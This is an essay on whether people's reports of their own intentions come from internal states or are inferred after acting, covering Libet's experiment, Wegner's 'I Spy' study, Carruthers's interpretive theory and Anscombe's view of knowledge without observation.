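# Are reports of our own intentions read from internal processes or inferred after the fact?

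## What is being asked, and the clock experiment that raised it

A self-report of intention is a statement by an agent that it intended something, or about what it intended, when it came to intend it, or why. Courts weigh such statements, friends accept or reject them as excuses, and psychologists use them as data on the causes of voluntary action. Their source is disputed. The speaker may be drawing on a state that existed before the action, or may be inferring the answer afterwards from the action and its results, much as an onlooker would.

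A woman walks into a dim room and presses the light switch. The lamp comes on, someone complains about the glare, and she says "I meant to." Perhaps she was in a state a moment earlier that counts as an intention, and her statement depends on it. But she also knows that her hand went straight to the switch, that nobody pushed her, and that the lamp came on. She could conclude from those facts alone that she had meant to press it, and she might well say the same words with the same confidence.

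A woman who switches on a light when she gets home could report four things about her intention: that she had one, and did not just brush the switch by accident; when it arose, whether in the doorway or already in the car; what it was for, such as finding a letter on the table; and why she formed it. She would probably say she formed it because the room was dark, though she may press that switch every evening out of habit, dark or not. She can be right about one of these things and wrong about another. For example, she may be right about the letter but wrong about what prompted her to act. Similarly, an experiment in which people misdate their intentions does not show that they were wrong to think they had any.

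It also matters which intention she is talking about. *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?*, a review by Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues (2023), distinguishes a distal intention, to do something later, from a proximal intention, to do it now. If she resolved in the car to put the light on as soon as she got in, that was a distal intention, while her intention to press the switch at this moment was proximal. The review also separates intending from wanting. In its example, a man wants to go to two parties, in two cities, at the same hour. What he will do remains open until he forms an intention to go to San Diego and starts making travel plans. Urges belong with wants, since people often don't act on them and sometimes intend not to.

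People may perform some voluntary acts without first having a conscious proximal intention. Han, Steinborn and Cao (2026), in *Decoding time from space*, retell a case from the philosopher John Searle, in which someone absorbed in a philosophical problem suddenly decides to walk across the room. The person walks consciously and voluntarily, but without a prior conscious intention to do so. Asked afterwards, they would presumably say they meant to get up, but it is unclear what they would be dating if asked when they first intended to.

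### Libet's experiment

Much of the modern argument starts from Benjamin Libet's attempt to time a proximal intention with a clock. Wilhelm Wundt, a founder of experimental psychology, had earlier asked people to watch a moving pointer and say where it stood when they perceived an outside event, and he knew that their answers were often inaccurate. Libet, a physiologist in San Francisco, used the same kind of device to time an urge.

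In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) asked whether people become aware of wanting to move before or after the brain starts preparing the movement. They recruited six college students and reported results from five. Each student sat about two metres from a round screen with a clock-like scale around its edge. A spot of light circled the scale every 2.56 seconds, so one "second" on the dial lasted about 43 milliseconds (ms). Students looked at the centre of the screen, waited for the spot to complete one revolution, and then sharply flexed the fingers or wrist of their right hand whenever they felt like it. In most sessions, the researchers also told them to let the urge "appear on its own at any time without any preplanning". Electrodes on the forearm picked up the first muscle activity, which served as time zero. The spot kept moving for at least another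 half second, so its final position did not reveal the answer. Within a few seconds, the student said where the spot had been at the moment they had been asked to report.

That moment differed between series of forty trials. In some series the students reported the clock time at which they first felt the urge or intention to move (W). In others they reported the time at which they actually moved (M). In a third kind of series the students did not move. Instead, the experimenters delivered a faint pulse to the back of the hand at unpredictable times, and the students reported when they felt it (S). The experimenters knew the right answer only for S, so they used it to measure each person's error in using the clock. The students reported either by reading off the dial or by saying whether a stopped spot lay before or after the position they remembered, and the two methods gave similar values.

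Meanwhile electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow negative drift in brain activity over the motor areas before a self-initiated movement. The drift is too small to measure reliably in a single trial, so Libet and colleagues lined up forty trials on the muscle activity and averaged them. They obtained these mean times, relative to the first muscle activity or, for S, to the pulse:

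| Event | Mean time (ms) |
|---|---|
| Start of readiness potential, series with some preplanned movements | about −1,025 |
| Start of readiness potential, most series with only spontaneous movements | about −550 |
| W, first urge or intention to move | −204 |
| M, actually moving | −86 |
| S, feeling the pulse on the skin | −47 |

In the spontaneous series of the table's second row, the drift began about 350 ms before W. In five other spontaneous series, the main drift began later, at about −270 ms, and the gap was under 100 ms by one measure of onset and over 300 ms by another. In all 37 series, the averaged potential began before the mean W. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain initiates even a spontaneous act unconsciously, though they allowed that a conscious veto was possible in the last 150 to 200 ms before the movement. Philosophers and neuroscientists have since argued about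 whether this threatens free will. That debate concerns what causes the movement, but W also raises the separate problem of what causes the report.

### A report that always comes after the movement

The students always reported W after they had moved, when they had already felt the hand flex and watched the spot travel on. Triggiani and colleagues separate four times that are easy to confuse in discussions of the experiment: when the brain state of intending begins, when the person becomes conscious of it, what time the person reports, and when the person makes the report. Libet put the first at −550 ms, the second at −150 ms, the third at −200 ms, and the fourth a few seconds after the movement. He calculated the −150 by correcting the reported −200 for the roughly 50 ms error in timing the skin pulse, assuming that people misjudge the time of an urge by as much as they misjudge the time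 of a touch. Libet and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had an independent measure of when the urge became conscious.

So W could be a reconstruction. A student with no access to the urge might still know roughly when the hand moved and assume that people want to move shortly before they do. If this student placed the urge a fifth of a second before the movement, the average W would be −200 ms, as in the experiment, so we can't tell from the mean alone whether participants had access to the urge. A milder possibility is that the student registers the urge but the memory of moving distorts its reported time. Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026), in *Action fluency and conscious intention*, note that any such bias would pull the reported intention towards the action, and Lavazza (2016), in *Free Will and Neuroscience*, describes an experiment in which delayed feedback after a button press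 shifted W later.

Libet and colleagues anticipated the objection and gave two replies. First, the students said that they had concentrated on their earliest awareness of the urge, and that watching for an urge felt different from noting a movement. This is weak support, because it uses one introspective report to back up another. Second, the order of the tasks seemed to affect W. When the M series came first in a session, so that the students had just been attending to their movements, their later W judgements averaged −240 ms, against −191 ms when the W series came first. Attention to the movement seemed to push W away from it, the opposite of the suspected distortion. But there were only ten sessions of each kind, and the difference fell short of the usual two-sided threshold for significance (P = 0.076). If the difference is real, it also raises a problem for Libet, because task order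 can then move W by some 50 ms, and nothing suggests that the urges themselves came earlier when the M series came first.

Better evidence that people have access to something that precedes the movement comes from a question Libet's team asked after each series of forty movements. They asked whether any movement had come as a surprise, with no awareness of an urge beforehand. Three of the five students said that in some series a few had. Someone who always deduced an urge from having moved would have had no surprises to report. However, this bears on whether there was an intention, not on when it arose, and the students answered only after all forty movements.

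The figure of −200 ms also varies between studies. Triggiani and colleagues collect averages from later studies, ranging from −74 ms to about −355 ms, the latter from a study in which individual values varied widely. They also cite a meta-analysis of almost forty Libet-style experiments, in which asking for an "urge" instead of an "intention" widened the gap between W and the movement by 28 ms. One team repeated the whole 1983 design except the practice with skin pulses, in which Libet's students learned how far off their reports had been. W came 105 ms later than in the original and M 117 ms later. Participants reported both the movement and the pulse as later than they really were, whereas Libet's students had reported them as earlier. The team suspected that the missing practice caused the differences.

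Some of the trouble comes from the clock, because a person using it has to locate a moving object, and Han and colleagues describe how people remember such an object as further along its path than it was. A keypress, the usual movement in later versions, also lasts more than 200 ms, and people may differ over which part of it counts as the moment of pressing. These problems are a reason to distrust W as a measurement in milliseconds, but they do not show that W is a reconstruction, because an inaccurate report can still depend on the internal process it describes.

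### What the readiness potential may be

On the traditional reading, the start of the readiness potential is the start of preparation, or an unconscious decision to move. If that is right, a person who says "I decided just then" places the decision about a third of a second too late. On the newer reading, the person had not yet made a decision at −550 ms, so the report did not miss one.

On this account, activity in the motor system wanders up and down at random all the time, and a movement follows when it happens to cross a threshold. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, works with a model of this kind, the leaky stochastic accumulator. In its standard form the activity x changes in each small time step Δt by

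Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

Here I is a weak constant push, which in Libet's task would come from the instruction to move at some point. The leak, kx, pulls the activity back down, and cξ√Δt is random noise, where ξ is a new random number at each step and c sets the strength of the noise. The push alone leaves x below the threshold, and a run of upward noise carries it over.

This would produce a smooth drift beginning half a second before the movement because an experimenter who averages backwards from movements selects the stretches in which random activity happened to end high. The activity changes slowly, so it was usually fairly high a little earlier too. The same thing happens with river levels. If you average a river's level over the days before each of many floods, the average climbs steadily towards the flood. Yet nothing on the first day of the climb made the flood inevitable, and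 on many other occasions the river rose as far and sank again. Those occasions are missing from the average because no flood followed. Schurger adds that noise in the nervous system itself drifts slowly instead of varying independently from one instant to the next, and he examines how the model behaves with noise of that kind.

Libet and colleagues considered a random-walk model in 1983 but thought it changed little. They argued that something would still have to bias the random process when the averaged potential starts, so an unconscious trigger would still come first. In the accumulator model, however, the push can stay constant for the whole trial and the average will still rise before each threshold crossing, without any trigger where the rise begins.

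The newer reading is not settled. *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* (2023) accepts that the decision may come late but cautions that the evidence for a role of random fluctuations is so far only indirect, and *Probing for intentions* (2025) describes the meaning of the potential as still contested. *The performance of mind* (2026) points out that, on either reading, Libet's students had consciously decided to flex the hand before any drift began. They already had the distal intention, so only the proximal one was in question, and at most their awareness of the exact moment came late.

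If the decision falls close to the movement, then a W of −200 ms is not obviously too late, and this removes one reason to think that people misreport their decisions. But the timing of the decision cannot show whether people consulted it when making their reports, because the imaginary student who subtracts 200 ms from the time of the movement would also look accurate.

### A test for read-out and inference

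An experiment could distinguish the two by changing one possible source of the report while holding the other fixed. Let E be the relevant state before the action, L the evidence that arrives with or after the action (the feel of the movement, the click of the switch, the lamp), and R the report. The report is a read-out to the extent that changing E with L held fixed changes R, and an after-the-fact inference to the extent that changing L with E held fixed changes R.

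The same report can be both read from internal processes and inferred after the fact. W, for example, would be partly read out and partly inferred if it moved 60 ms earlier when the urge came 100 ms earlier and the movement was identical, and 30 ms later when the movement seemed to happen 100 ms later and the urge was identical. We can make the same two comparisons with the woman at the switch. We could keep the press and the lamp the same but suppose her hand had slipped, and ask whether she still says she meant to press it. Or we could keep her intention the same but have the switch start a fan, and ask whether she still says she pressed it for the light.

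The phrase "held fixed" matters because an earlier state usually affects the action too. If people who intend sooner also move sooner, their reports will track their intentions even if they infer those intentions only from the movement. Libet's experiment could not separate reports based on the intention from reports inferred from the movement. It varied neither the urge nor the evidence of moving, and it measured the readiness potential only as an average over forty trials, so it could not show whether W varied with brain activity from one movement to the next. Later researchers have had to change what follows the action, intervene on the brain, or interrupt people before they act, when there is no movement to infer from.

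The accuracy of the woman's report does not determine whether she inferred her intention or read it out, because she could infer it correctly from the lamp or read it out and get the time wrong.

"Inferred" and "after the fact" also mean different things. A person can infer an intention before she acts, by noticing the words "better put the light on" in her inner speech and concluding that she is about to do so. She can also say an hour later what she intended, from a memory that depends on the earlier state, and that report is still a read-out. The inner speech example shows that E has to name a particular state. If her answer would change with the words in her head but not with the intention behind them, it is a read-out of her inner speech and only an inference about what she intends.

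## The view that we infer our intentions

The social psychologist Daryl Bem developed self-perception theory in the late 1960s and early 1970s. He proposed that people learn about their attitudes and feelings partly by observing their own behavior. For example, someone who wonders whether she likes jazz may notice that she is always putting it on and conclude that she does. Bem thought that people depend on such inferences most when their inner cues are weak or ambiguous.

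Bem wrote about attitudes, but people can infer their intentions in the same way. In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), the psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley cite evidence that young children sometimes assume after acting that they had intended to do what they did, and that adults do the same when someone disrupts what they are doing.

In *Telling More than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson applied the idea to people's reasons. Shepherd describes one of their experiments in *The apparent illusion of conscious deciding*. In what looked like a consumer survey, people examined four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, yet people preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. When the experimenters asked why, nobody mentioned the position of the stockings. *Mental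 imagery and the illusion of conscious will* (Rimkevičius, 2021) adds that when the experimenters suggested position as the reason, people firmly denied it.

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people can't observe the process behind such a choice, so they explain it using a general theory of why people choose things. Shoppers prefer stockings that are well made, so a shopper who prefers one pair assumes it must be better made. Her answer may well be right, but it is a guess that an onlooker with the same theory could make without knowing anything about her mind.

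The experiment concerns why the shoppers chose a pair, and they still knew that they had chosen and which pair it was. Shepherd illustrates the difference between knowing what you chose and knowing why with a father, Dan, who has two children and one ice cream sandwich. Dan tells himself that he will give it to the more deserving child, pictures his daughter's delight, and gives it to her. He doesn't realise that he favours her, and he may later invent a story for his son about how much she deserved it. But he knew that he had pictured her delight, and he may have been fully aware of deciding to give it to her. To extend the inference view from reasons to intentions, its defenders need evidence that people also infer whether they intended anything.

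### Apparent mental causation

Wegner and Wheatley offered both a theory of that kind and an experiment to support it. They proposed that people feel they have willed an act when they "interpret their own thought as the cause of their action". They described someone who looks at a tree on a windless day and gets the idea that a certain branch is about to move, and it moves. If this happened again, she would start to feel that she was moving it. In their view, much the same happens with our own arms and legs. An idea of what her arm will do comes to mind, the arm does it, and she concludes that she willed it.

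She would not have this feeling if the branch had moved before she thought of it, if something else had moved instead, or if she had noticed a lumberjack moving the branch. Wegner and Wheatley call the corresponding conditions priority (the thought comes shortly before the act), consistency (the thought fits the act) and exclusivity (the act has no other visible cause).

Wegner and Wheatley illustrate priority with a woman who thinks of tipping a bowl of soup over her boss's head, forgets about it, and does it days later at a dinner party. She would not feel she had willed it. Nobody had measured how recent the thought must be, so they guessed about three seconds, from how quickly the mind wanders, or at most 30, from how long people can remember an item without rehearsing it. On their theory, then, a firm distal intention does not make an act feel willed unless the thought comes back just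 before the act.

Dowsing is a case where consistency fails. Slight wrist movements can make a forked stick swing sharply up or down, but the dowser can't easily predict the swing from the movement. She finds no earlier thought of her own that matches the swing, so she attributes it to an outside force.

On exclusivity, Wegner and Wheatley describe experiments in which a student and a partner shared a pair of "yes" and "no" keys, with the partner's fingers resting on the student's. The student heard easy questions and had to answer for the partner by sensing the partner's unconscious muscle movements. The partner worked for the experimenters and heard no questions. The students answered 87% correctly, so the knowledge must have been their own, yet they credited the partner with 37% of the influence. Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow also found in *Clever Hands* that students who tried to answer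 such questions at random were still right more often on easy questions than on hard ones. This suggests that their knowledge influenced their answers unintentionally.

People with tics look like a counterexample to the theory. They often expect the movement, the movement fits the expectation, and nobody else causes it, but they deny intending it. Rimkevičius replies that they probably also think they ought not to make the movement, so their thoughts don't fit the act. They may also regard the movement as a symptom, which gives them another explanation for it.

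On Wegner's theory, people are conscious of the earlier thought of an act, and infer only that this thought caused the act and therefore counts as an intention. Their report is partly a read-out of that thought, because without the thought the same movement would feel less intended.

It is also unclear which judgement the theory explains. *A problem for Wegner and colleagues' model of the sense of agency* (2010) points out that Wegner and his co-authors sometimes discuss the belief that conscious thoughts cause actions and sometimes the judgement about who performed an action. A person could be wrong about either and still be right that she had an intention.

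### The "I Spy" experiment

Wegner and Wheatley tested whether people would feel that they had intended an action that someone else performed. Each of 51 undergraduates worked with a partner who posed as another student but was working for the experimenters. The two sat facing each other with their fingertips on a small board mounted on a computer mouse. Together they moved it in slow circles, which moved a cursor over a picture of about fifty small objects, such as a swan and a car. After 30 seconds, the student heard 10 seconds of music through headphones, and the two had to stop the cursor while it played. The student then marked a line from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop", and Wegner and Wheatley converted the mark into a percentage.

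The student also heard a single word on each trial, supposedly as a mild distraction, and believed that the partner was hearing different words. The partner actually heard only instructions. On four trials, the instructions were to steer the cursor to a particular object, such as the swan, and stop there midway through the music. The student heard the object's name at a different time on each of these trials: 30 seconds, five seconds or one second before the forced stop, or one second after it. On the remaining 23 or 32 trials, the partner let the student choose where to stop.

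On average, the students rated the forced stops as 52% intended and the stops they were free to make as 56% intended, a small difference. Their ratings of forced stops also depended on when they had heard the word. Wegner and Wheatley show these averages only in a graph, but Shepherd puts them at about 44% for a word 30 seconds before the stop and about 60% for a word five seconds before it. Reimer, in *Against the Illusory Will Hypothesis*, gives up to 65% for a word one second before. The rating was lower when the word came a second after the stop. Wegner and Wheatley concluded that a well-timed thought can make people feel they intended an action that the thought cannot have caused.

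Wegner and Wheatley used the free trials to check whether hearing "swan" had led students to push the cursor towards the swan, since the conclusion would not follow if it had. The students stopped an average of 7.60 centimetres from an object when they had just heard its name, and 7.83 centimetres from it when they had heard the name of something not in the picture. The difference was not significant, so hearing the word alone did not seem to make students move towards the object.

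The effect of timing rests on few ratings. Each student could give only one rating per timing, and the partner often failed to force the stop, for instance because the cursor was too far from the object. This left between 27 and 40 usable ratings per timing, and only eight students gave all four ratings. The statistical test allowed for the missing ratings, and its result was just inside the usual threshold for significance (p < .05).

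Later experiments tested the same idea with different tasks. Henk Aarts, Ruud Custers and Wegner had people try to stop a square moving across a screen, when the computer could also have stopped it. People claimed more responsibility for the stop when primed with the position where the square would stop. In *Everyday Magical Powers*, by Pronin, Wegner and colleagues, people were more likely to believe they had harmed someone with a voodoo hex if the experimenters had first induced them to think ill of the victim. These results support the general claim that a prior thought makes people feel more responsible for what follows. But the experiments didn't repeat the "I Spy" procedure, so they don't show whether its pattern of ratings would recur in a larger sample. Someone who believes her hex worked is also mistaken about what happened to another person rather than about her own intentions.

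### What the students may have been rating

Reimer argues that, with two people pushing one board, the students could easily have taken "how much did you intend the stop?" to mean "how much of the push was yours?" A student could not tell whether the partner was leading or following, because each kept adjusting to the other. If the students were rating their share of the push, we would expect ratings near the middle of the scale whether the stop was forced or free.

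The philosopher Sven Walter, whose criticisms Rimkevičius summarises, suggests that on some forced trials the students did decide to stop on the object. The partner could reach only a few objects in the time without arousing suspicion, and students often wanted to stop on the one they had heard named. The check on free trials does not rule this out. A student who hears "swan" may not steer towards the swan, but when the cursor drifts over it anyway, she may well decide to stop there. She would be right that she intended to stop, and wrong only in thinking that her intention stopped the cursor. Wegner and Wheatley report that students often searched the picture for the object they had heard named.

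The free trials provide a better argument for the inference view. If the students had direct access to their decisions, it is odd that they rated their own free stops at only 56%. Rimkevičius reports an anonymous reviewer's suggestion that the students might have assumed from the start that control was shared, and that nothing in their experience corrected this assumption. Rimkevičius thinks this partly defends Wegner's reading. However, the partner's hand was on the board in these trials too, so the students may have been right to claim only part of the credit.

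The students were judging a shared action. Shepherd expects that people who decided to stop the board and then stopped it alone would give ratings close to 100%. The woman who presses a light switch by herself has no partner whose contribution she could mistake for her own, so the experiment gives little reason to think that she is wrong about whether she meant to press it, or that she has to work it out.

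### Disowning one's own decisions

Rimkevičius accepts most of these objections and turns to two newer experiments in which people disowned their own decisions. Schlegel and colleagues hypnotised people and instructed them to squeeze a stress ball whenever a semicircle appeared on a screen. After waking them, the experimenters told them that the equipment was about to calibrate itself and might make their forearms contract. The participants squeezed the ball at each semicircle, but most believed that the machine was responsible and reported no feeling of having willed the movement. Their brain activity did not differ significantly from when they later squeezed on explicit instruction.

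Olson and colleagues asked people lying in a broken scanner to choose a number from zero to one hundred, and told them either that the machine could read their thoughts or that it could influence their thoughts. People told that it could influence their thoughts reported a weaker sense of agency. Some said that the number had seemed to enter their minds from outside, or that they had tried to change it and failed.

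If people could look up their decisions, a cover story should not make them deny having decided. But the experimenters told both stories before people acted, so the stories may have changed how people acted as well as how they described it. Someone who expects a machine to plant a number in her head may wait for one to occur to her instead of choosing, in which case she is right to report that she did not choose it. Hypnosis may also have changed how the squeeze came about, although Rimkevičius thinks the similar brain activity counts against this. Even if people did deny decisions they had made, that is the opposite of the mistake "I Spy" was designed to demonstrate, in which people claim a decision they never made.

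### Carruthers's theory

Wegner allowed that people can directly inspect their thoughts about an act, but the philosopher Peter Carruthers holds that they never have direct access to their decisions, even while making them. According to his interpretive sensory-access theory, people work out what others think and want using a "mindreading system" in the brain, and they use the same system on themselves. They therefore know many of their own mental states only by interpreting themselves.

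The system has more to go on in one's own case. It receives a person's inner speech, mental images and bodily feelings, as well as her behaviour and circumstances. What it does not receive, according to Carruthers, is her propositional attitudes: beliefs, desires, intentions and other states whose content is a claim or a plan. Shepherd reconstructs the argument about decisions in three premises:

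1. If a person has no introspective access to a mental event, that event is not conscious.
2. People have no introspective access to the events in which they form propositional attitudes.
3. A decision to act is such an event, because to decide is to form an intention.

It follows that no decision is conscious. Some philosophers reject the first premise because they count a mental event as conscious if its content is available to guide thought and action, whether or not anyone can introspect it. The third premise fits the common view among philosophers that deciding is forming an intention. Most of the dispute is therefore about the second premise, which Carruthers defends with a wide range of findings, many on confabulation. For decisions, he relies on "I Spy" and an experiment with magnetic stimulation of the motor area.

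An obvious reply is that people hear themselves decide. Shepherd imagines a worker who has been wondering whether to go home early. She says to herself "I'm leaving" and stands up. The words are conscious, and they seem to be her decision. Carruthers answers that a genuine decision has to lead to action without any further reasoning about what to do, whereas her words lead to action only because she interprets them, comes to believe that she has decided to leave, and already wants to do what she has decided. Since this further reasoning is unconscious, he concludes that the words are evidence of a decision, or help to bring one about, but are not themselves the decision. Shepherd disputes this account of how the words lead to the action, and other philosophers reject the theory as a whole.

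On Carruthers's theory, the worker can interpret her inner speech before she moves, like the woman who notices the words "better put the light on" in her head. The theory therefore does not imply that the worker reconstructs her intention after the action.

If people can report an intention before they move, that would be a problem for the view that people learn of their intentions only by watching what they do. It would not refute Carruthers, because they could still have inferred the intention from a phrase or an image.

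### Knowing a decision through mental imagery

Rimkevičius develops this possibility into a proposal about how people know of decisions they have not yet carried out. People sometimes say they had decided to move even though a signal stopped them before they did. Since they had no movement to interpret, he suggests that they interpreted "internal behaviour", meaning a mental simulation of the action. In this simulation, the brain starts the process that would normally produce the movement but halts it at the last stage, and the person experiences a mental image of the movement or its effects. Someone who is asked at that moment whether she was about to move would naturally take the image as a sign that she was.

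A person can form the image without deciding. In Rimkevičius's example, a person who has to answer yes or no may say "yes" to herself, imagine what would follow, and then say "no" aloud. She may already have decided on "no" and said "yes" to herself only to check that she didn't need to change her mind. People tend to imagine what they are about to do, so a person who treats such rehearsals as decisions will usually be right, but she will sometimes credit herself with a decision she never made.

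*Volition, Introspection, and Imagination*, a short abstract with preliminary results, describes a first test with 22 people. In one task, they waited three seconds, pressed a button spontaneously, and reported when they had decided to press it. In another, they spontaneously imagined moving, pressed the button three seconds later, and reported when they had imagined it. In questionnaires afterward about what they had experienced, most reported that they almost always said something to themselves at the moment of deciding.

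The brain signal before a real movement also correlated with the signal before an imagined one, and more strongly in people who found it easier to imagine movements. According to the abstract, this suggests that the signal before a movement partly reflects mental imagery. The abstract also proposes that people have reliable but indirect access to their decisions before they act.

These results suggest that people have material from which they could infer a decision, but not that they use it. If a person's decision causes her to say "now" to herself, she will report inner speech whether she learned of the decision from the word or already knew of it. To tell these possibilities apart, an experimenter would have to change the inner speech without changing the decision. The participants also said that imagining felt active and deciding did not. If they knew of their decisions only through imagery,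 imagining and deciding might be expected to feel more alike, although the theory doesn't require it.

### From some mistakes to all reports

Defenders of the inference view have to argue from a set of mistaken reports to a claim about every report, including the correct ones. Not all of them make so broad a claim. In *The mind's best trick*, Wegner writes only that experiences of will "frequently depart from actual causal processes". Elsewhere he goes further, and *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism* attributes to him the claim that conscious intentions are never among the causes of the corresponding actions. But that claim is about what intentions cause, not how we know what we intend. A person could have direct access to an intention that had no effect on her movements, or infer one that caused them.

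Rimkevičius makes the more relevant argument, from the pattern of people's mistakes. People can be wrong about whether they decided, when, what and why. For instance, they date an intention later when feedback from a button press arrives late, and they defend choices that an experimenter has secretly swapped. They make the same mistakes an onlooker would, because both rely on the same misleading evidence, as one would expect if people worked out their own decisions the way an onlooker does. Rimkevičius asks why people would judge by unreliable external cues if they had reliable internal access.

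One answer is that internal access may be real but imprecise. A diner who thinks a wine tastes better because she has seen the price is still tasting the wine. Her mistake shows that the price affects her judgement, but it is poor evidence that the taste does not. Bem's own theory allows for this, since he thought people rely on outside evidence to the extent that their inner cues are weak.

The experiments also use tasks in which inner cues are likely to be weak. Few people have a strong intention about where to stop a shared cursor, or which number to pick inside a scanner. Experimenters choose such tasks because people make mistakes in them, so we can't tell from the results how often people are wrong about their intentions when they decide to leave work or switch on a light.

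Mistakes about reasons are the best documented but have the least bearing on the question. As Rimkevičius acknowledges, someone can be wrong about why she decided and right that she did. The inference view requires evidence that people misjudge whether they decided at all, and for that it depends on "I Spy" and the two experiments with cover stories.

Shepherd also mentions Fiala and Nichols's objection that people who confabulate often begin with "I don't know" and seem unsure of what they say, whereas people are usually confident when they report what they have just decided. This difference in confidence could mean that the two kinds of report come from different processes, or that the same inference produces more confidence when it has better evidence. A person who has just said "I'm leaving" to herself has very good evidence that she intends to leave.

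Besides citing the mistakes, Carruthers argues that one mindreading system explains how people understand both themselves and others. Shepherd does not claim to have refuted him, and says that Carruthers may turn out to be right that people never consciously decide. But the imagery version of the theory is hard to test, because a defender can attribute almost any accurate report to an earlier phrase or image. An experimenter would need cases in which people made different decisions while their inner speech, images and behaviour stayed the same. If their reports still matched their decisions, they would be using something other than the evidence Carruthers allows them. The theory also implies that people with little inner speech or imagery would find it harder to say, before they act, whether they have decided.

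## The view that we know our intentions directly

If a driver signals left and her passenger asks what she is doing, she can answer "turning left" at once, without checking the indicator or the position of her hands. Many philosophers and some neuroscientists conclude that people know their intentions directly. The philosophers mean that the driver does not need to observe herself to know what she is doing, while the neuroscientists mean that her brain's preparation for the movement produces an experience of intending, which she can then report.

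Either claim could be true without the other. Triggiani and colleagues give the example of signalling for a left turn, which a person may intend without being conscious of the intention at the time. A driver who had no particular experience as she signalled could still say, without looking, what she was doing.

### Knowing without looking

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave the philosophical claim its best-known form in *Intention* (1957), where she argued that people know what they are intentionally doing "without observation". The 3:16 AM interview *How far do you have to go before it's a crime* illustrates the idea with someone standing on your foot. If you protest and he looks down and says "I now see that I am!", he was not doing it intentionally. If he had been, he would have known without looking.

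Anscombe modelled our knowledge of our intentions on the way people know the position of their limbs. A person usually knows that her knee is bent without working it out from a tingle in the knee. Teichman (2022), in *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge ‘without Observation’*, traces the idea of knowledge without observation to Wittgenstein, Anscombe's mentor. On Teichman's definition, a person knows something without observation if she can say it with unique authority and without any grounds, but could in exceptional cases be wrong. Anscombe thought the possibility of error was what made it knowledge. She did not count being able to say where it hurts as knowledge, because nobody merely thinks she knows where she feels pain.

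Anscombe compared intention to a shopping list. A man fills his basket from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he takes. Suppose tea is on both lists but the basket contains coffee. The detective has to correct his list, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, whereas the shopper has to change what is in the basket. For Anscombe, a statement of intention is like the shopper's list. It does not record what the person is doing, so she can make it without observing herself. But the comparison doesn't explain how the shopper knows what is on his list, and if he had lost it, he might well look in the basket and guess.

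Anscombe also describes someone who says to himself "Now I press Button A" and presses Button B. She says his mistake was in what he did, not in what he said. Slips like this are a problem for the idea that people learn their intentions by watching their own behaviour. If the man went by where his finger landed, he would conclude he had meant to press B, but he says he pressed the wrong button. Such slips are less of a problem for Carruthers, who thinks people interpret their inner speech as well as their behaviour. The man had just told himself "Button A", so he could infer his intention from that.

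Anscombe's argument also concerns only the grounds that a person could give. Someone who knows that her knee is bent cannot say how she knows, but her brain is using signals from her muscles and joints. In the same way, an unconscious process may have inferred the driver's intention from evidence that she cannot cite. The argument therefore counts against conscious inference but not against the unconscious inference that Carruthers proposes.

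Anscombe was not trying to describe a mental process. She thought it useless to explain intention by introspection, and she denied that an action has some extra feature that makes it intentional. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), some of her followers hold that intending is not a mental state at all. On their view, a person who intends to do something is already on the way to doing it, even if she has barely begun. If they are right, there may be no separate earlier state for a report to depend on. But the encyclopedia describes someone who intends to walk home by the shortest route and has already taken a wrong turn. She can no longer take that route, and it is hard to explain what she is trying to do without mentioning a mental state.

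### Learning what one intends by deciding

The philosopher Richard Moran thinks that people know what they intend by considering what to do. Vierkant (2015), in *How Do You Know That You Settled a Question?*, illustrates this with a similar case about belief. If someone asked whether you believe that the sun never shines in Scotland, you would think about the weather there rather than look for a belief in your head.

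Vierkant gives the example of a woman addicted to gambling. She may know from her past behaviour that she will probably gamble tonight, but this prediction does not give her an intention to gamble. If she thinks it over and decides not to gamble, she has formed an intention and knows what it is, although she may gamble anyway. Anscombe also noticed that a person who intends not to do something can announce on that basis that she won't do it, yet believe and say that she will.

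However, people do not always intend to do what they think best. A smoker may conclude that she ought to quit and still intend to go on smoking. Someone with two equally good routes home will intend to take one, though she has no more reason to take it than the other. In both cases, the person could not learn what she intends by considering what she has most reason to do.

Alex Byrne argues in *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* that people know all their mental states by attending to the world, but he calls intention "a particularly difficult case". He and Kieran Setiya connect a person's knowledge of her intention with her view of what she is doing or is going to do. On this approach, she can go from "I'm going to buy petrol" to "I intend to buy petrol". Sarah Paul objects that people tend to say "I intend" when they are unwilling to say "I'm going to". An MIT seminar handout, *Intention*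 (2015), gives the example of someone who intends to get petrol on the way home but adds that she might forget.

Paul (2015), in *The Transparency of Intention*, proposes instead that people can learn what they intend by consciously deciding. Someone who picks the left-hand route knows that she intends to take it because she has just decided to, even if nothing favoured that route. Paul adds that she can still know what she intends after she has forgotten making the decision.

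Paul describes this as theorizing about oneself, so on her account knowledge of intention is direct only in that it doesn't depend on watching what one does. People infer that they have an intention from a decision they made before acting, so their reports are still read-outs of that decision. Paul also allows that inner speech and imagery may be all that people are aware of when they introspect. She then disagrees with Carruthers mainly about whether such a conscious event can be a decision.

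### Whether a decision can be conscious

Shepherd defends that possibility using the philosopher Alfred Mele's account of deciding, in which a person forms an intention through the brief mental action of assenting to a plan. Assenting is more than saying "I will do it" to oneself. A decision is conscious if the person is aware of making it the whole time she is making it. She is aware of such a decision from the start, whereas she would become aware of a lamp coming on a moment after it happened.

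Shepherd replies to Carruthers that people might have introspective access to their decisions even if they lack it to their judgements, so Carruthers needs evidence about decisions in particular. Most of the evidence concerns why people acted or judged as they did. Someone reaching for a mug of coffee is unaware of the small visual corrections that guide her hand, but she knows that she is reaching for the mug. Shepherd thinks she could likewise be aware of a decision without being aware of everything that shaped it.

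Besides "I Spy", Carruthers cites an experiment by Brasil-Neto and colleagues as evidence about decisions. People heard a click and chose whether to move their left or right index finger. The click came from a magnetic stimulator, which the experimenters sometimes aimed at the motor area of the brain. When people moved within 200 ms of this stimulation, 80% chose the finger on the opposite side from it. Slower responses showed no such bias. People were not aware of any influence on their choice.

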